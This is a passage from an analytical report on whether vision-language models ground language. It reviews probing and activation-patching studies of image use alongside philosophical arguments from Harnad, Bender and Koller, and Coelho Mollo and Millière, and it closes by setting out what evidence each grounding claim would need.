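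The high scores in the fourth column are less impressive than they look. This probe receives the difference between the model's vectors with and without the image, and the label comes from the same two runs. The probe may detect little more than the model's refusal to answer without the image. Anyone who can run the model twice can also compare the two answers directly, without a probe.

The label is also a weak measure of whether a model ignored the image. A model that correctly reads "yellow" from a photograph of a banana is still labeled "mirage" if it also guesses "yellow" without the photograph. The probe therefore predicts whether the answer would have been the same without the image, not whether the model used it.

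The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the wording gives the answer away. In the other, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They support this with a measure of how much the question helps the model find the right answer:

log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD's radiology questions, so the latter, if anything, made the right answer less likely. These averages don't establish that the model imagines scans. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and didn't alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

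### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A probe can be almost perfect and still detect something that plays no part in the model's answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It tested ten open VLMs, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, so that the picture conflicted with the language prior. At the last layer, the colour in the picture scored higher than the usual colour on 58% (InternVL2-8B) to 96% (LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B) of the items.

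A linear probe could identify the colour in the picture from early layers of every model. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and above 0.99 halfway through. The probe did about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". So when a model wrongly answers "yellow", its vectors usually still encode blue, and the researchers conclude that the error comes from how the model resolves conflicts between the picture and its prior.

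The similar results for right and wrong answers are good evidence for this. They also found that, across seven models, the gap between the last layer's scores for "blue" and "yellow" correlated strongly with success (0.85), but this adds less than it seems to because that gap practically determines the answer. On CoMMuTE, pictures often shifted VGAMT's probabilities in the right direction without overcoming a preference based on the text, which suggests a similar problem with ambiguous words.

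Researchers have to change the information in a model to find out which of it the answer depends on. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, copy some of its vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied vectors from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. When they replaced the vectors at every position in one layer, between 60% and 84% of the answers switched from the colour in the picture to the usual one.

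This is close to guaranteed, because everything the model computes after that layer then comes from the yellow banana. Replacing only some positions is more informative. In seven of the nine patched models, replacing only the image positions had at least 97% of the full effect, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2% of the answers. At that depth, the information that determined the answer was still in the image positions.

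### Which parts of a model choose between picture and prior

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used pictures from the same collection but varied the question. They showed five models a picture, such as one of a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models did well on the first question. They answered the second correctly only 18% to 56% of the time, and their mistake was mostly to report the colour in the picture.

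The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that collect information from other positions in the sequence and give each position a weight. Patching showed that 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads had a large effect on the choice between the two colours. The researchers switched off the heads in this group that promoted the choice, and tested only items where the model had answered both questions correctly. Between 68% and 96% of the answers to the "usually" question changed, compared with 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question. They conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to override it with stored knowledge.

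Part of this asymmetry may come from how they found the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to a word such as "usually". When they instead compared two pictures with the same question, switching off the heads they found changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. That is still less than the effect on the "usually" question, but by a much smaller gap.

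Attention weights would have been a poor guide to these heads. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads attended more to the image when the question was about the visible colour. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally for both questions but collected different information, and switching them off changed 89% to 96% of the "usually" answers.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) shows that the components that determine whether a model follows an image or conflicting stored knowledge may not be the ones it needs in order to see. Strengthening and weakening attention in selected heads of LLaVA-NeXT could raise the share of answers that followed stored knowledge to 74% or lower it to 16%. But suppressing image attention in the heads that push answers towards the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged, whereas removing the image reduced it to chance.

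A picture of a blue strawberry conflicts with the model's prior, but the question about it isn't ambiguous. The wording strongly favours one answer, and the question specifies whether to follow the picture, whereas "He is holding a bat" does neither. These experiments therefore show how models can weigh a picture against a prior, but not that the same heads choose between the meanings of "bat".

### Blocking a route and finding the one in use

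Researchers can also block attention between two parts of the sequence and measure how much accuracy drops. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows why this measurement can mislead.

Information from the picture can reach the last position, where the model produces its answer, by two routes. The last position can read it directly from the image positions, or the words of the question can pick it up first and pass it on. To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses, the team ran it on one picture and inserted the vectors for the question's words from a run on another picture. The words and the image positions then pointed to different answers. In separate runs, they blocked each route. The table gives the results for natural photographs:

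| Task | Answers that followed the inserted word vectors | Accuracy after blocking image to last position | Accuracy after blocking image to question words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Position of one object relative to another | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

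Patching with a second picture shows that when the model names an object, it normally reads the answer directly from the image positions. Blocking that route does no harm, because the model can switch to the other one. Blocking tests only whether the model can do without a route, so on its own it would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use the direct one. The preferred route also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the words of the question to name an object.

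When the team gave the model an image of random noise but inserted the vectors for the question's words from a run with the real photograph, the model still named the right object 81.9% of the time. A model can therefore get its answer from the image without attending to the image as it answers, because the information has already moved into the word vectors.

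## What the evidence means for claims that models ground language

People often call vision-language models grounded by definition, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The claim is that images connect a model's words to the things those words are about, and that the model therefore understands the words better than a text-only model does. The experiments described so far tested only whether a picture changes how a model interprets a sentence. Concluding from the results that models do or don't ground language requires further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

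### Harnad's dictionary

The dispute goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the dictionary learner, and that its output has meaning only for the people who read it.

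His proposed solution starts with perception. A system forms copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, so it can identify something as a horse. Names learned this way can ground other words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight.

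Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features from sensory patterns paired with names, which is close to how CLIP learned from captioned pictures. His behavioural test was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but he added that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning.

Harnad has more recently put more weight on action. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) counts a word as directly grounded for a speaker who can both recognise and manipulate its referent in the world. About 1,000 such words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A VLM can recognise apples in photographs but can't pick one up, so it meets at most half of this condition.

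### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents behind them, and understanding an expression as recovering its intent. The paper argues that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation from any amount of text, because it sees expressions but never intents.

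In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to questions of this kind. The models might still not know what the words refer to, but then it is hard to say what conversation could test this.

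Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. Such a model couldn't be used to find out how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captioned photographs supply the link, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. Their main argument therefore doesn't count against VLMs. However, they caution that children learn language through interaction and shared attention. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and training on captions is more like watching television than talking to someone.

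Under their definition, disambiguation is also a small instance of understanding. The word "mole" has two dictionary meanings, and a listener uses the situation to work out which one the speaker intends. A model that uses a photograph to choose the right meaning has recovered part of the speaker's intent.

### Images as neither necessary nor sufficient

Some recent work, such as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still holds that text alone is ungrounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, and they begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding. The table's last column, which this report adds, lists the tests from earlier sections that are relevant to each.

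| Sense of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to | Relevant tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs in the world | None without a theory of reference |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented inside the system | Paired pictures; changes to a model's internal vectors |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | Scores without the picture |
| Communicative | What two speakers agree they are talking about | Questions that fit several objects in a picture |
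| Epistemic | Facts in a store of knowledge | Scores without the picture |

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding link one representation to another without explaining how any of them comes to be about things in the world, such as dogs. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to through a causal chain, and a process of selection, such as learning, must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

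On this account, a model can ground language without images. People who have seen dogs wrote the text it learned from, so the text carries information about dogs. Most people know about enriched uranium in the same indirect way. Developers then fine-tune chatbots to give truthful answers, which favours internal states that carry accurate information about the world.

Images also aren't enough to make a model's words refer to things in the world. CLIP's training rewards it for giving similar vectors to a picture and its caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this to give its vectors the function of representing the world correctly. To separate the two kinds of grounding, they imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich links between words, sights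 and movements. But it would have learned from records that people produced, just as a language model does, and the links alone wouldn't make its words refer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on CLIP seems too strict by their own standards. They allow that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may acquire the function of tracking the board, since that is the most efficient way to predict the moves. Registering the dog is presumably also the most efficient way to find the caption for a photograph of a dog. If their reasoning holds for the board game, CLIP may acquire the function of tracking things that captions regularly name. Their more general point would still hold, because the grounding would come from the training and not merely from the model's ability to accept images. They also allow that some vision-language models could qualify, such as those built on language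 models and fine-tuned for truthfulness, and in a later blog post they point to robot models whose training ties perception to successful action.

Harnad replies to the claim that images aren't necessary. Blind people learn a lot about colour from what others tell them, but they understand it because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A text-only model has no words grounded this way, and in his view some words must be grounded directly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

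*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the two, noting that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them. So even on an account generous to models, showing that a model understands its words requires a separate argument from showing that they refer.

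### The argument from missing images

A sceptic could argue from the no-image tests like this:

1. Grounded understanding requires using the image.
2. Models give the same output without the image.
3. So models lack grounded understanding.

Grounding language doesn't require using an image every time one is present. Someone who reads "The speed limit is 30" under a photograph of a road can understand the sentence without looking at the photograph. A more plausible requirement is the ability to use an image when the words leave something unclear. A single case in which a model doesn't use the image doesn't show that it lacks this ability.

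Wang and colleagues built a router that withholds some pictures from a translation model. Those pictures can't affect the output, but the model uses the pictures it does receive. It would therefore be a mistake to deny grounding whenever the output stays the same, because this model would then gain and lose its grounding from one sentence to the next.

The claim that outputs stay the same is also true of only some items. Models kept most of their accuracy in the *Mirage* tests because many of the questions could be answered from the text alone. As the yellow banana example showed, an unchanged answer doesn't mean the model ignored the image when it had one.

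A better version of the argument uses image-dependent items:

1. A model that can ground words in images will usually choose the meaning a picture shows, if the sentence leaves the meaning open and the model recognises what is in the picture.
2. This model recognises what is in the picture but doesn't choose the meaning shown.
3. So this model can't ground these words in images.

This argument is reasonable, but few results meet its conditions. Gated Fusion, trained on Multi30K, did no better than guessing on CoMMuTE, but nobody established that it recognised the objects in CoMMuTE's photographs. The conclusion would also apply only to that trained system, because the same design learned to use pictures when trained on AmbigCaps. In the study that tested six newer models with matching, random, contradicting and missing pictures, all six did worse when the picture showed the opposite meaning,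 so their outputs depend on what pictures show.

Models sometimes recognize what an image shows but still give the wrong answer. For example, some answered "yellow" for a blue banana although their vectors encoded the blue. But a model could fail in this way even if its words were well connected to its visual input.

### The argument from high scores

The most common argument in favour has the opposite weakness:

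1. The model answers most questions about pictures correctly.
2. Answering them requires connecting the words to what the pictures show.
3. So the model makes that connection.

Benchmark questions about images do not always require the images. A small text-only model outscored radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark without access to the X-rays. Bender and Koller had suggested that when a system scores above the level at which human annotators agree with each other, the task probably contains statistical patterns unrelated to meaning. This warning sign is less reliable now that models outperform people at many real tasks, but it would have been correct for the X-ray benchmark.

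Questions that a model can answer from the text alone aren't evidence for or against grounding. It is more informative to measure how much a model's accuracy improves when it is given the images. GPT-5.1's large gain on MMMU-Pro, for example, shows that it gets information from the images. But anything in an image that correlates with the right answer can produce such a gain, even if it has little to do with the words in the question.

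### The argument from correct disambiguation

Paired pictures give the favourable side a much stronger argument:

1. Given one ambiguous sentence and two pictures, the model chooses the meaning that each picture shows.
2. The sentence is the same both times, so the pictures must make the difference.
3. A model could do this only if its words were connected to the things they are about.
4. So the model's words are connected to things.

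Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for most of CoMMuTE's sentences, so the first two premises hold for it. The dispute is whether such a choice requires a connection between words and things, or only a learned association between words and kinds of pictures.

*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues that a match between the structure of a model's word vectors and the structure of its image vectors is only a resemblance, which doesn't fix what a word refers to. Suppose twelve colours are evenly spaced around a circle, and a model represents only how similar they are to each other. Turning the circle by one step preserves every similarity but attaches each colour word to the wrong colour. Counting rotations and mirror images, 24 ways of matching the words to the colours preserve the similarities, so similarity alone can't determine which one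 is correct.

This is a serious problem for a model that has only structure, but less serious for a VLM, which learned from paired words and pictures. One picture of something red paired with the word "red" rules out all but two of the 24, and a second pair leaves only one, unless its colour is directly opposite red. Such pairs don't answer the critique's other objection, that the model's vectors lack the historical and normative relations that would make an answer wrong for the model itself, not just by our standards.

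Those who think models ground language can best reply that grounding may consist of a learned association. In Harnad's 1990 account, a name is grounded because a system has learned to pick out the right category from its sensory features, and he describes that connection as purely causal. If a model recognises moles in photographs, drawings and unfamiliar gardens, and this determines how it translates "mole", then calling the link "only" an association doesn't identify anything missing.

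The best sceptical answer is that models may connect words only to photographs, not to the things photographed. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model with image input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. No CoMMuTE score could refute this, because the score measures how well a model performs, not how it learned. For example, NLLB-SigLIP, which matches texts with pictures much as CLIP does, did well on CoMMuTE's items. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about CLIP, it would still lack reference, though there would be a much stronger case for grounding under Harnad's original proposal.

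Part of the dispute is empirical, however. If a model has learned only that green photographs go with *taupe*, no account of grounding would say its words are connected to moles. There is little evidence on whether translation models learn more than this. VGAMT relied more on the scene as a whole than on separate regions, so some of its correct choices may well have come from the background.

The text-only translator NLLB also did well on CoMMuTE, using descriptions of the pictures written by a VLM. Choosing the right meaning therefore does not prove that a translator's words are grounded in vision, because NLLB has never processed an image. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a combined system has representations with content, and they leave the question open.

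No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to use tests with swapped, paired or missing images to argue directly about whether models understand language. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They infer from tests without video that much apparent progress in video understanding is progress in language. But their claim is about how much models gain from videos, not whether the models' words have meaning.

### People skip pictures too

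People often say less than they mean and rely on the situation for the rest. Pezzelle (2023), in *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, regards this as a useful feature that makes language more efficient. "They", for instance, can leave open the number and gender of the people the speaker means. Human speakers combine such words with non-linguistic information quickly and effortlessly, and Pezzelle argues that a system meant to master language as people do must also be able to handle these words.

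People can understand a sentence without a picture when the words are enough. The German translators of Multi30K worked without the photographs, and most of their sentences needed no correction. The sceptic's first argument implies, implausibly, that they lacked a grounded understanding even of those sentences.

Those translators had no choice, though, so their work doesn't show what people do when a picture is available. Eye-tracking experiments come closer to showing this. *The effect of linguistic and visual salience in visual world studies* (Cavicchio, Melcher and Poesio, 2014) summarises earlier findings that what listeners see rapidly affects which object they take a phrase to refer to, and that the words also affect where they look.

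With ambiguous grammar, the results are mixed. *Does a walk-through video help the parser down the garden-path?* describes an experiment with instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". When listeners saw two apples, the scene could lead them to interpret "on the towel" as identifying which apple to move, a reading people are thought to favor less otherwise. A similar experiment with sentences such as "Tickle the pig with the fan" contradicted this. People's use of a scene seems to depend on the kind of sentence, as it does for models. However, these experiments concern how people process a sentence as they hear it, not what they finally decide it means.

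*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021) has a design that would allow a closer comparison. Twenty English–French translators each had to choose the correct French translation from two options for 400 English sentences. They saw anything from no surrounding text to the five preceding sentences, marked the words that helped them, and rated their confidence. The study didn't use pictures, but adding a photograph as another kind of context would show how much people rely on it, and researchers could give models the same items.

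Judged against people, a model can reasonably skip a picture it doesn't need, but it still fails when it ignores a picture it needs to interpret the sentence or describes one that isn't there.

### What each claim would need

"The model grounds language" can express claims of very different strength, and people often use evidence for a weak claim to support a stronger one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
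| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures affect the output | The same texts with matching, random and missing pictures, and differences larger than those between repeated runs | A high score with pictures |
| The model uses pictures to interpret ambiguous text | Image-dependent sentences with two pictures each, and the right meaning for both much more often than guessing would give | Outputs that change with the picture |
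| It connects the word to the thing shown | Choices that survive a new background and switch when only the object changes; changes to the vectors for the object that change the answer | Correct choices for one pair of typical photographs |
| It has a general ability to do this | Success with new words and unfamiliar objects, across several kinds of ambiguity | Success with common words that have two familiar senses |
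| Its words refer to things in the world | A defended theory of reference, and evidence that the model meets its conditions, such as a suitable training history | Any test score alone |
| Images make it understand language better | A comparison of models that differ only in whether they trained with images, and a stated definition of understanding | A lead over a text-only model that had no access to the picture's content |

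New words make a good test of general ability because a model can't have already learned associations for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which an agent in a virtual room looked at an object, received the text "This is a dax", and later had to pick up a dax after the objects had moved. They have little doubt that the agent's words refer, at least to things in its virtual world. Harnad's zebra example suggests a similar test for VLMs. A researcher could define a made-up animal in words, use its name in an ambiguous sentence, and check whether the model can use a picture of the animal to find the right reading.

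The claim that images improve understanding needs the most careful comparison. If only one of two models receives the picture, the test measures access to information, which a written description might also provide. A fairer experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, one with matching images and one with mismatched images, as Caglayan and colleagues did for translation, and then test both without images. If training with pictures improves a model's understanding of words, the copy trained on matching images should still do better.
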